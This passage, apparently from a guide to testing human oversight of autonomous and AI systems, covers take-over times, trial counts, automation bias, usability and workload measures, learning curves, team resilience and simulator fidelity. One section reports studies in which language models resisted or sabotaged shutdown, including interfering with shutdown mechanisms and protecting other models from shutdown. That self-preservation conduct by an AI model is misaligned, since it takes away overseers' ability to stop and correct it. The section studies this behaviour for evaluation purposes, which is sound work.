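The averages add up. If the stages vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up, to 6.25, so the standard deviation of the total time is 2.5 seconds. The average attempt finishes with 1.5 seconds to spare, which is 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6 standard deviations. If the total time is normally distributed, 27 percent of attempts take longer than that margin allows, and the system ends up in the water. It would still pass if the report gave only the average.

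The breakdown also shows which stage to spend money on. Brakes that respond a second faster would cut the failure rate to 16 percent. An alarm that halved the average and standard deviation of the detection time would cut it to about 5 percent, because detection is the most variable stage.

The time available varies too. If it averages 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, the original failure rate rises from 27 to 32 percent. The shape of the response-time distribution matters most when operators have plenty of time. Human response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which a lognormal curve (one in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed) represents better than a normal curve. With 12 seconds available, the lognormal curve gives 25 percent failures and the normal curve gives 27. With 18 seconds, the lognormal curve gives 0.8 percent and the normal curve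 gives 0.1. Testers who want to claim that failures are rare therefore need to measure the slow responses instead of inferring them from the average.

When no crew can react fast enough, designers can make the system stop by default. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, reviewers must verify before development that an autonomous weapon will complete an engagement within a time consistent with the commander's intent, or else stop or obtain further orders. If the operator responds too late, the mission is lost, but the weapon does not continue without orders. The guidebook also covers designs in which a monitor switches from the AI to a backup when it classifies the AI as unreliable. If the backup is a person, testers have to check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

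### How long drivers take to resume control

Driving researchers have the most data on response times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Take-over time runs from an alert or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 average times reported in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

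The range is between group averages, so individual drivers varied more. Several conditions made drivers slower:

| Condition | Added to the average (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Alert only visible, compared with sound or vibration | 1.41 |
| Holding a device | 1.33 |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | 1.19 |
| First take-over, compared with the second | 1.00 |
| No alert | 0.58 |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 |

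The figures for visible alerts and closed eyes each rest on five or fewer studies. Across studies, the average and the standard deviation were highly correlated (0.82). Conditions that slow drivers down therefore tend to both raise the average and widen the spread, and each effect leaves less margin in the time budget.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time to take over. This makes it hard to tell how fast they could have been, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers resume control in a simulator with no emergency. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and more variable than those who had been monitoring the car. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range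 as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour travels between 60 and 800 metres. The slowest driver might have been much faster in an emergency, but a designer planning a routine handover before a motorway exit has to allow for drivers that slow.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, and that collisions come from the outliers. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds and swerves into the next lane would improve the average take-over time. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

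### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose 18 drivers each face one fault and all of them stop the vehicle in time. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that all 18 stop in time is (1 − p)¹⁸, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 15 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, drivers could still be failing to stop in time in about one of every seven faults.

To show that the failure rate is below p, testers need n clean trials, where (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. A single failure increases the number considerably:

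| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If they keep adding runs until the result looks good, the stated confidence is wrong.

The trials must also be independent. Six drivers who face three faults each provide 18 results, but a slow driver is likely to be slow every time. If results from the same driver have a correlation of 0.5, the 18 runs provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and the true failure rate could be as high as 28 percent. Drivers are also less surprised by repeated faults. In the driving studies, the second take-over was one second faster than the first. A claim about how drivers handle an unexpected fault therefore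 needs 59 different drivers rather than repeated tests of the same driver. The count starts again if a software update changes how the vehicle fails or warns the driver.

### Do overseers correct the AI's errors?

Many overseers review recommendations at a desk, with less time pressure. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair, either alone or with advice from one of two AIs. The "generic" AI favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality. Participants knew which AI they had, and the researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

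Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those working alone had favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Yet even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. An auditor who counted overrides would have concluded that oversight was strong, although the overrides did not remove the discrimination.

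The payment scheme may have contributed, because participants earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, whether or not the choice was fair. Real employers create similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

An overseer who rejects a wrong answer also needs a better one to replace it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, their own answer was right only 28.9 percent of the time.

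*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors, not scans, it doesn't show how often the AI misled them or whether they did better without it.

Human oversight sometimes works. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, cites British child-welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. In the writers' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Behaviour can also change after a trial ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier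 behaviour, which a one-day test would have missed.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this duty is hard to enforce because proving bias often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Fault injection avoids part of this problem. Even when nobody knows which of two applicants is better, testers can plant an obvious error, such as a degree that the AI has misread, and count how many overseers catch it. A good score would not show that they would also notice subtle discrimination.

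### Do AI models obey instructions to stop?

Whether a vehicle stops on command depends on its radio and brakes, but an AI agent built on a language model may receive its stop command as a written instruction, which the model may not follow. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) tested whether models would allow a shutdown before they had finished a task. Models differed widely, and some interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message, the opposite of what a developer might have expected.

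*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time, while most results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. All three date from 2025, so their results don't describe the newest systems.

The wording of the task also affects test results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that business users almost never stress it. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left this language out of their prompts and still found models that acted to keep other models from being shut down. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a benchmark of realistic, harmless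 scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at roughly 16 percent.

Small changes in a prompt can change the result, so 59 trials without a failure under one wording are weak evidence about another. Testers should vary the wording, the task and how much of it remains unfinished. They should also test the model and the software around it separately. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output has no effect until a program executes it. A stop control in that program that the model cannot access can work even if the model doesn't follow an instruction to stop, and testers can check it as they would a conventional safety control.

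### Does a human veto secure control or assign blame?

The case for a human veto is that a person may catch a failure the designers did not foresee. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real ability to prevent it. Madeleine Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. *Humanwashing* (2026) uses the idea in its critique of legal requirements for human oversight.

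Chiou and Lee's *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* discusses two common conditions for meaningful control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons and intentions, and "tracing" requires that people can link its decisions to responsible humans. A name on an approval form helps only with tracing. Chiou and Lee argue that the two conditions together still leave out problems that arise from moment to moment as people and machines interact, and that supervision for the sake of accountability is not enough.

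*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer who monitors a system effectively and can step in may provide better protection than one who approves each decision perfunctorily. An overseer who has to approve 300 decisions in a morning can veto any of them but has time to examine almost none, so requiring human approval for every decision does not ensure effective control.

Testers can measure whether a particular veto secures control. In the supply-vehicle trial, drivers prevented harm in 21 of 40 faults. Without the veto, the vehicle would have come to harm in nearly all of them, so the veto is worth keeping. But drivers failed to prevent harm in the other 19, so the veto should not be the only safeguard, and investigators should not assume that a driver whose vehicle ends up in the water was negligent. If half of a group of trained drivers fail in the same situation, an investigator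 should examine the alarm and the time budget before disciplining the driver.

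## Trials of learnability, usability and adaptability

The drivers in the fault-injection trial had finished their training and supervised a vehicle that never changed. An army that buys the vehicle will also have recruits who have never used it, and the manufacturer will keep updating it. Testers can judge usability in an afternoon by watching drivers do a few set tasks. To judge learnability, testers must follow new drivers until the drivers reach a stated standard, which may take days, and test them again weeks later. To judge adaptability, testers must introduce a disturbance to a practised team and watch long enough to see whether the team recovers.

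### Success, time and satisfaction

The international standard on usability, ISO 9241-11, divides it into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Testers usually measure these as the share of tasks that people complete correctly, the time or effort they need, and their ratings afterwards. Suppose 20 drivers wearing gloves try to enter a route and 17 succeed. The success rate is 85 percent, but with so few drivers the true rate could be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent. The average time should include only successful attempts, because a driver who gives up after ten seconds would make the screen seem faster to use than it is.

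The best-known satisfaction questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke wrote in 1986. Military testers use it too, and *Training*, an archived page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists SUS scoring among the classes for its staff. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and even-numbered ones are unfavourable. Testers subtract 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtract each even-numbered answer from 5, add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5. If a driver's odd-numbered answers total 21 and the even-numbered ones total 9, the score is ((21 − 5) + (25 − 9)) × 2.5 = 80.

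SUS scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Someone who answers 3 throughout gets 50, which is a poor result because averages in published studies are close to 70. Someone who agrees with every statement also gets 50, since five statements are favourable and five are unfavourable. The SUS therefore avoids the small upward bias that the Jian trust checklist has because more of its items are favourable than unfavourable.

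### Workload before and after a disruption

A driver may complete every task and still be close to overload. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, measures workload with six ratings from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly people think they did. In the original version, people then pick, from each of the 15 pairs of factors, the one that added more to their workload. A factor's weight is the number of times they pick it.

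| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 990 |

This driver's weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many testers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, which here is 52. Two reports on the same vehicle could therefore differ by 14 points only because of the scoring method.

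A single rating at the end of a run also misses changes during it. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had six expert railway signallers rate their workload aloud every two minutes on a nine-point scale made for their job. Each signaller worked three half-hour simulator sessions, each with a different level of automation. Halfway through every session, the researchers closed a station platform.

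| Automation | Workload before closure | Workload after | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: software routes trains by the timetable | 1.77 | 3.69 | 84.8% |
| Medium: trains follow preset paths | 3.31 | 4.37 | 81.8% |
| Low: signaller routes every train | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75.2% |

High automation gave the lowest workload and the best performance, but workload more than doubled when the platform closed. The average workload for the whole session, 2.74, does not show this increase. Workload may rise more in real disruptions, because Balfe and colleagues deliberately chose a disruption that needed few phone calls and little use of the rule book.

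### Easy to use and wrongly trusted

None of the ten SUS statements is about whether the system's output is correct, and agreeing with one of them, about feeling confident using the system, raises the score. A driver who wrongly believes that the vehicle stops at water can therefore honestly give it a very high score.

The measures of success and time can have the same defect. Suppose the vehicle proposes ten routes, two of which go through deep water. One driver spends 40 seconds checking each route against the terrain map and replaces the two bad ones. Another taps "accept" for all ten, taking five seconds each. If testers count a task as complete when the vehicle has a route, both drivers score ten out of ten and the second is eight times as fast. The second driver scores only eight if the route must also be safe. Usability trials should therefore include tasks in which the system is wrong,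 and testers should time how long drivers take to override it.

Testers who rely only on operators' ratings may prefer an arrangement that performs worse. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), Demir, McNeese and Cooke summarise three studies in which a navigator, a pilot and a photographer operate a simulated drone, communicating by text chat to photograph ground targets. In the first study, the researchers told the navigators and photographers in half of the teams that their pilot was a computer, although all 20 pilots were ordinary participants. Those teams liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload, but they planned less and photographed targets less efficiently.

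### How long learning takes

People usually get faster with practice, by large steps at first and smaller ones later. A common model is the power law of practice:

T(n) = T(1) × n⁻ᵇ

Here T(n) is the time the nth attempt takes, and b is the learning rate. Suppose a recruit takes 100 seconds to set up the supply vehicle on the first attempt, and b is 0.3. Each doubling of the number of attempts then cuts the time by about 19 percent, so the tenth attempt takes about 50 seconds.

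If the army's standard is 30 seconds, the recruit needs

n = (100 ÷ 30)^(1/0.3) ≈ 55.3

and so first meets it on attempt 56. A session of ten attempts would show a recruit who has halved their time and is still far from qualifying. At ten attempts a day, the recruit would qualify on the sixth day.

The only safe way to show that recruits can reach a standard is to continue the trial until they reach it. Fitting the curve to ten attempts and extrapolating would save time, but small errors in b make a large difference. The recruit meets the standard on attempt 32 if b is 0.35, but not until attempt 124 if b is 0.25. The curve may also level off. For example, the vehicle's start-up checks might prevent anyone from finishing in less than 35 seconds. A curve that falls from 100 seconds towards 35 can also reach 50 on the tenth attempt, while staying within five seconds of the original curve over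 the first ten attempts. Recruits following the original curve meet the standard on attempt 56, but those following the other curve never do.

The standard for qualifying should include accuracy, because recruits can get faster by skipping checks. It should also require several good attempts in a row, since one fast attempt may be luck. Testers should report how many recruits had qualified by the end of each day instead of the average time, because the average can meet the standard while a third of the class is still failing.

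### Retention and the quality of training

A retention test brings people back after a gap without practice. One simple measure is the share of the original learning effort that they are spared:

savings = 1 − (attempts to regain the standard ÷ attempts first needed)

Savings, the reduction in attempts needed, are 79 percent for a driver who needed 56 attempts at first and 12 after a month away. Separate groups of drivers should return after one week, one month and three months, because each test is also practice. The tests should cover the tasks that the system normally does itself. A driver who sets up the vehicle daily will remember how to do that, but may not have steered it by hand since the course ended.

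Trainees can also rate the course. *Measuring Training Efficacy* (Lillard, Vickers and colleagues, 2022) presents the Operational Assessment of Training Scale, developed with the US Army's test organisation. The scale has two factors, the relevance and efficacy of the training, and a short form with three items for each. Such ratings can reveal that a course left out something soldiers needed, but only a performance test shows whether they learned what it covered.

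When newly trained soldiers do badly, the problem may be the training or the system. Giving experienced operators the same tasks helps to show which. If the experts take 30 seconds and the recruits take 60, more or better training could close the gap. If both take 60, the army should examine the design of the screen. The comparison works only if the recruits are typical of those who will use the vehicle.

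Training can also prepare teams for surprises. In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen trained 26 teams of drone operators using one of three methods. Some teams learned a fixed procedure. In others, members learned about their teammates' jobs (cross-training). For the rest, the researchers disrupted the usual ways of coordinating during practice, so that the teams had to find new ones (perturbation training). All the teams then flew simulated missions, three of which tested their response to something new. Perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than the others on two of the three, and cross-trained teams had the highest average on the third. Teams that had learned the fixed procedure adapted least well.

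### Disturbing a team that works

In a perturbation trial, testers wait until a team is performing steadily, disrupt its work, and measure how far performance drops, how long it takes to recover and what level it regains. Suppose two convoy teams each deliver 20 loads an hour until a bridge closes. Their output drops, then rises steadily from its lowest point.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
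| Lowest output (loads per hour) | 8 | 4 |
| Time until output levels off | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Level regained (loads per hour) | 18 | 20 |
| Loads lost in the first hour | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Team B's output drops further, but it loses half as many loads, and Team A never fully recovers. Testers should define recovery in advance, for example as ten minutes at 95 percent of normal output. They also need some undisturbed runs for comparison, because teams may improve with practice or tire whether or not a bridge closes.

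Grimm, Gorman and colleagues applied this approach to the drone simulation in two experiments, with 22 and 30 teams (*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, 2023). The navigator and photographer believed their pilot was a computer, but it was a hidden experimenter. In automation failures, information disappeared from a team member's display for five to seven minutes. In autonomy failures, the "computer" misunderstood messages or left a target before the photographer had finished. Both experiments ended with a cyberattack in which the pilot gave false information and flew towards enemy territory. The second experiment added problems such as screens that shut down one after another and a broken chat link from the photographer to the pilot.

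Grimm and colleagues scored resilience by subtracting a team's efficiency on the target affected by the failure from its efficiency on the next target. In one case, efficiency rose from 622 to 935 points out of 1,000, a gain of 313. In another, it rose from 938 to 974, a gain of only 36, although performance was better on both targets than in the first case. The researchers therefore also sorted teams by how well they did on each target. They counted 29 teams that usually did well on both, 9 that did badly and then recovered, and 19 that did badly on both. These counts add up to 57, five more than the number of teams that took part, so the proportions are only approximate.

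The researchers also timed how quickly teams changed their way of working, with a method that Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, had tried on four unplanned failures. Every second, the simulator recorded the state of the messages, controls and aircraft. For each two-minute window, they calculated the entropy

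H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window spent in state i. A system that stays in one state has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally between four states has an entropy of 2. The researchers interpret higher entropy as more reorganisation, and they noted when it first became unusually high, when it peaked and when it was last unusually high.

Entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight in both experiments. In the first, teams that reorganised sooner after an autonomy failure also photographed the affected target more efficiently, with correlations of about −0.33 for the aircraft data, which accounts for roughly 11 percent of the variation in efficiency. The researchers calculated 192 correlations there, of which about ten would be statistically significant by chance, and after automation failures some of the significant correlations were in the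 opposite direction from the one expected. They also defined "unusually high" entropy relative to the same failure period, so every failure has a recovery time, even if the team never solved the problem. For now, the drop, recovery time and level regained are easier for a test officer to interpret than entropy.

### A good pilot in a mediocre team

The second of the three studies that Demir and colleagues summarise used a real software pilot, built on a computer model of human cognition. Before it worked with any human teammates, the pilot completed 120 test runs with simple software agents. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports that the software pilot averaged 889 points, compared with 767 for human pilots in the later experiment.

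The researchers then compared ten teams that had the software pilot with ten that had an ordinary participant as pilot and ten that had a trained experimenter. Teams with the software pilot did no better overall than those with an ordinary participant and photographed targets less efficiently. Teams with the experimenter, who used a script to prompt teammates for information at the right moment, did best. The software pilot could identify its own information needs but not its teammates', and its teams asked for information more than they volunteered it. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) note more generally in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that testers can't predict a team's performance from what they know about its members.

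The software pilot also malfunctioned when messages were ambiguous. Today's language models have this weakness to a much smaller degree, but new trials are needed to determine whether they are better at anticipating what teammates need.

In the third study, which appears to be the first of Grimm's two experiments, teams overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures as the missions went on. They may have become worse at catching the pilot's mistakes, or the later autonomy failures may have been harder to overcome. The last three missions all used the same kind of autonomy failure, in which the pilot misinterpreted target information. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by varying the order of failures between teams.

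### Relearning after an update

A model update is a disturbance that operators may not notice. Suppose the supply vehicle fails in 10 of every 100 situations, all of them in water, and its drivers have learned to take over there, so the team has no failures. An update then reduces the vehicle's failures to six, two in water and four at junctions in low sun. The drivers still take over at water but not at junctions, so the team now fails in four of every 100 situations. The team does worse with the improved vehicle because the drivers' mental model still describes the old version.

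Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2019 and proposed measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here compatibility is 86 out of 90, or 96 percent. Developers can calculate it without involving operators, but it doesn't show how quickly operators will adjust.

To measure how well drivers adapt to an update, testers can give them a prediction test before it, straight after it and again after practice, scoring the later tests against the new version's behaviour. They should score the situations in which the vehicle's behaviour has changed separately from the rest. Testing a second group who have never used the old version shows how much of the difficulty comes from old habits. If newcomers need 8 runs to predict the vehicle's behaviour at junctions and experienced drivers need 15, the old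 mental model accounts for the 7 extra runs. Testers can also give half of the experienced drivers a one-line notice about junctions to find out whether that is enough to overcome the old habits.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force, calls for user testing before each software update, especially when the update changes what the system displays or how it behaves. It also recommends asking users about usability afterwards. A full trial for every minor update would be impractical, but a compatibility check could show which updates need one.

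### Readiness levels and responsivity

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9 on the Technology Readiness Levels that NASA developed. A vehicle can reach a high level on that scale before any ordinary soldier has driven it. Human Readiness Levels, which became an American national standard in 2021, are a parallel scale for how far developers have adapted a system to its users and tested it with them.

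| Levels | Phase | What developers must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Research | Studied the relevant human abilities and limits, defined design guidelines, set requirements |
| 4–6 | Demonstration | Tested parts of the task, then prototypes in simulations, then the mature design in a realistic setting |
| 7–9 | Testing and use | Tested with representative users in the operational environment, then in missions, then monitored use in service |

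*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) proposes that an AI-enabled system pass a technical test and a human test at each readiness level. In its example, a model ranks maintenance jobs by urgency. At level 5, developers would check the model's rankings against those of experts, and maintenance staff would use the model's rankings to plan work in a simulation. The US Defense Department was adopting the Human Readiness Levels standard in 2025.

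A readiness level can go out of date, since a vehicle that reached level 8 in March may have a different driving model by June. Yalim and Handley want developers to reassess the level after every significant update, but they concede that what counts as significant is subjective. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that using the scale reduces errors or costs. The scale still gives a programme manager a reason to ask why the technology is at level 8 when the human side is at level 4.

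Lee and colleagues ask people to rate a machine's responsivity, which concerns how the machine contributes to adapting. Chiou and Lee propose five criteria for responsivity: whether the machine has the resources for its task and signals when it doesn't, anticipates its human partner's needs, makes the division of work clear, keeps track of the situation, and puts shared goals first. They derived these criteria from 15 known problems between people and machines.

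Testers could check some of the criteria directly, for example by planting a signal that the driver is likely to miss and counting how often the vehicle points it out. The fifth criterion needs more care because it would have the machine favour the commander's goals even when they conflict with the operator's. A vehicle that keeps driving because the commander wants the supplies, while its driver is trying to stop it, would meet that criterion but fail a test of governability.

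### Drivers who qualify without seeing a failure

Adaptable systems can make trust harder to calibrate. If the vehicle reroutes around three floods without notifying its driver, the driver sees three uneventful runs and learns nothing about floods. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues found that trust was related to team performance in the drone simulation, but this could be because trust helps a team succeed or because success builds trust.

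Quick learning has a similar drawback. Suppose the vehicle fails once in 100 runs and recruits make one run after each practice set-up. By attempt 56, when they meet the 30-second standard, 57 percent of them will never have seen it fail. They can operate the vehicle quickly, but their experience suggests that it never fails. If the vehicle were easier to learn, even more recruits would qualify without seeing a failure, because they would make fewer runs first.

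Instructors can plant failures in practice runs, but this takes time and may make the vehicle look harder to learn. A trial could measure the trade-off by training one group on ordinary runs and another on runs with several planted failures, then testing both groups on setting up the vehicle and predicting where it will fail. If the second group qualifies a day later but predicts twice as many failures, a programme that judges training only by its length will wrongly choose the course without planted failures.

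## Simulators and field exercises

Testers use simulators because they can repeat a run exactly, record all of it, and let a system fail without losing equipment. An army instructor will normally use one for that last reason, for example to show recruits a supply vehicle failing in deep water. Field exercises put real troops and machines on real ground, where testers control much less. What testers can learn about operators from either kind of trial depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it resembles the work.

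### Four kinds of fidelity

Equipment fidelity is how closely the controls, displays and machine match the real ones. Task fidelity is whether operators do the same tasks as in service, at the same pace and with the same distractions. Stakes fidelity is whether a mistake has the same consequences as in service. Organisational fidelity is whether operators have their usual crew, commander, rules and technical support.

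Improving one kind of fidelity does not improve the others. A simulator can replicate the vehicle's cab perfectly, but a driver whose only task is to watch for water will spot it sooner than one who is also answering the radio. A laptop game with realistic radio traffic might be a better test of whether the driver notices the water, but a much worse test of braking. Neither puts the driver under pressure from a sergeant who is angry that the convoy keeps stopping.

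Making an exercise more realistic in one way can make it less realistic in another. Live ammunition raises the stakes, but safety rules require cleared ground and predictable targets, which make the task less like combat. Simulated munitions let two platoons fight each other freely, but the stakes are lower because everyone knows that nobody will die.

The NRC classifies control-room simulators by five features: how much of the plant they simulate, whether every control stays in view, whether the interface is analogue or digital, whether operators sit or stand, and whether they use a mouse, a touchscreen or physical switches. All five concern equipment, so two simulators could match on every feature even if one had a real crew with its usual supervisor and the other had two strangers and a researcher.

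Testers should decide what they want to claim before deciding which parts of the test to make realistic. They need the real dashboard to measure how fast drivers can find the stop button. A cardboard mock-up might be enough to test whether drivers will stop a convoy against their commander's wishes, but the real commander has to take part.

### Six events with 114 soldiers

The Army armaments laboratory that worked for CaTE collected data at six very different events. Mezzacappa and colleagues report that 114 soldiers took part, most of them infantry.

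| Event | Soldiers | What they did | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top game | 13 | Planned attacks with imaginary robots and drones | Machines |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live fire | A mission of their own |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | Physical machines and danger |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used new systems against an opposing force | Live munitions |
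| Integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission planning in platoon exercises | A finished, settled system |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone or used a robot's gun | An enemy |

In the table-top game, a retired general led the soldiers through two attacks, each with three sets of equipment. The first set had no robots. The second, a forecast for 2030, had four quadruped robots carrying weapons and five lethal drones. The third, a forecast for 2040, had eight of the robots and ten drones. Repeating a mission with and without robots is a good way to learn how soldiers would use them. But the soldiers could only trust a description of the machines, since an imaginary drone fails only when the rules of the game make it fail.

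The two-day demonstration added real hardware. Ten soldiers took drones apart and reassembled them, watched them drop munitions and heard explanations of the drones' failures. The soldiers already had extensive experience with autonomous systems, so their trust ratings may be a poor guide to how an ordinary rifleman would react.

The force-on-force exercise brought the organisation into the study. It lasted three weeks, with day and night missions first for a platoon and then for a company. Eleven of the 18 soldiers belonged to a platoon that trained with a lethal drone and took it on these missions. They filled in trust questionnaires before and after training and after each set of missions, so the laboratory can see how the same people's trust changed with experience. Researchers also stayed with the soldiers for a month, with recorders on uniforms and packs, body cameras on operators and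 other cameras on tripods.

The laboratory built its virtual environment from the terrain and scenarios of the table-top game, and added difficulties and errors that had occurred in the game and the live exercise. Reusing these problems is probably the best idea in the programme, because the faults programmers invent tend to be tidy. The simulation also let the laboratory measure the soldiers' performance and reliance on the weapons under controlled conditions, and examine how trust varied with the level of autonomy.

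At the integration event, engineers connected new sensors, weapons, vehicles and radios through a common network, which platoons then used in exercises. On such a network, a soldier who gets bad advice from a mission planner may not know whether the planner or a sensor elsewhere is at fault, a problem that tests of a single machine leave out.

The live-fire event came closest to real use of the weapons and produced the least complete data. Eighteen soldiers, in three groups, trained with the drone and dropped training rounds on static targets. The system worked better for some groups than for others, and the trial ended when all three drones had broken. Six other soldiers trained with the armed robot, but it malfunctioned, and only four zeroed the weapon (aligned its sights) and completed a round of practice.

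Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on soldiers' trust, but it is more direct evidence of the drones' trustworthiness. It also complicates any analysis of the trust scores. Suppose a trial plans 60 drops, the last drone breaks after 30, and 24 of those 30 hit the target. The success rate is 80 percent of the drops made but 40 percent of the drops planned. Soldiers who flew early would also have seen a better system than those still waiting for a turn when it broke. A test plan should state how breakdowns will count toward the results.

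The laboratory had not yet analyzed most of the material when the overview appeared in 2025. It had run a factor analysis of its questionnaire on three of the events, with disappointing results, but it was still processing the video and audio recordings and had only planned its analysis of the focus groups. The overview doesn't report whether trust rose or fell at any event, or whether soldiers who reported more trust relied on the weapons more. According to its conclusion, the full interpretation of the data depends on future funding.

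Even a complete analysis could not show how realism affects trust, because the soldiers, machines and tasks all changed from one event to the next. Measuring that effect would require the same soldiers to carry out the same mission with the same drone in the simulator and in the field.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

According to the "lumberjack effect", a higher degree of automation improves routine work but makes performance worse when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and the degree of automation rises as it takes over later stages or does more within a stage. The finding comes from mostly simple simulations, and researchers have argued for years about whether it also holds in realistic ones.

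In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. For each study, they compared the ranking of conditions by degree of automation with their ranking by results, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. Tau averaged 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to take over. Workload and situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased.

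The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Six studies covered this change, but the figure for breakdowns, −0.90, came from only two of them, both by the same Berlin research group. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who also ran the transparency experiments in a nuclear simulator, tested the lumberjack model's predictions in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant. They worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson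 and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was no proper test, for five reasons:

- The wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant did not close, while the procedure system apparently went on working.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important, and operators can know that without knowing what the readings are.
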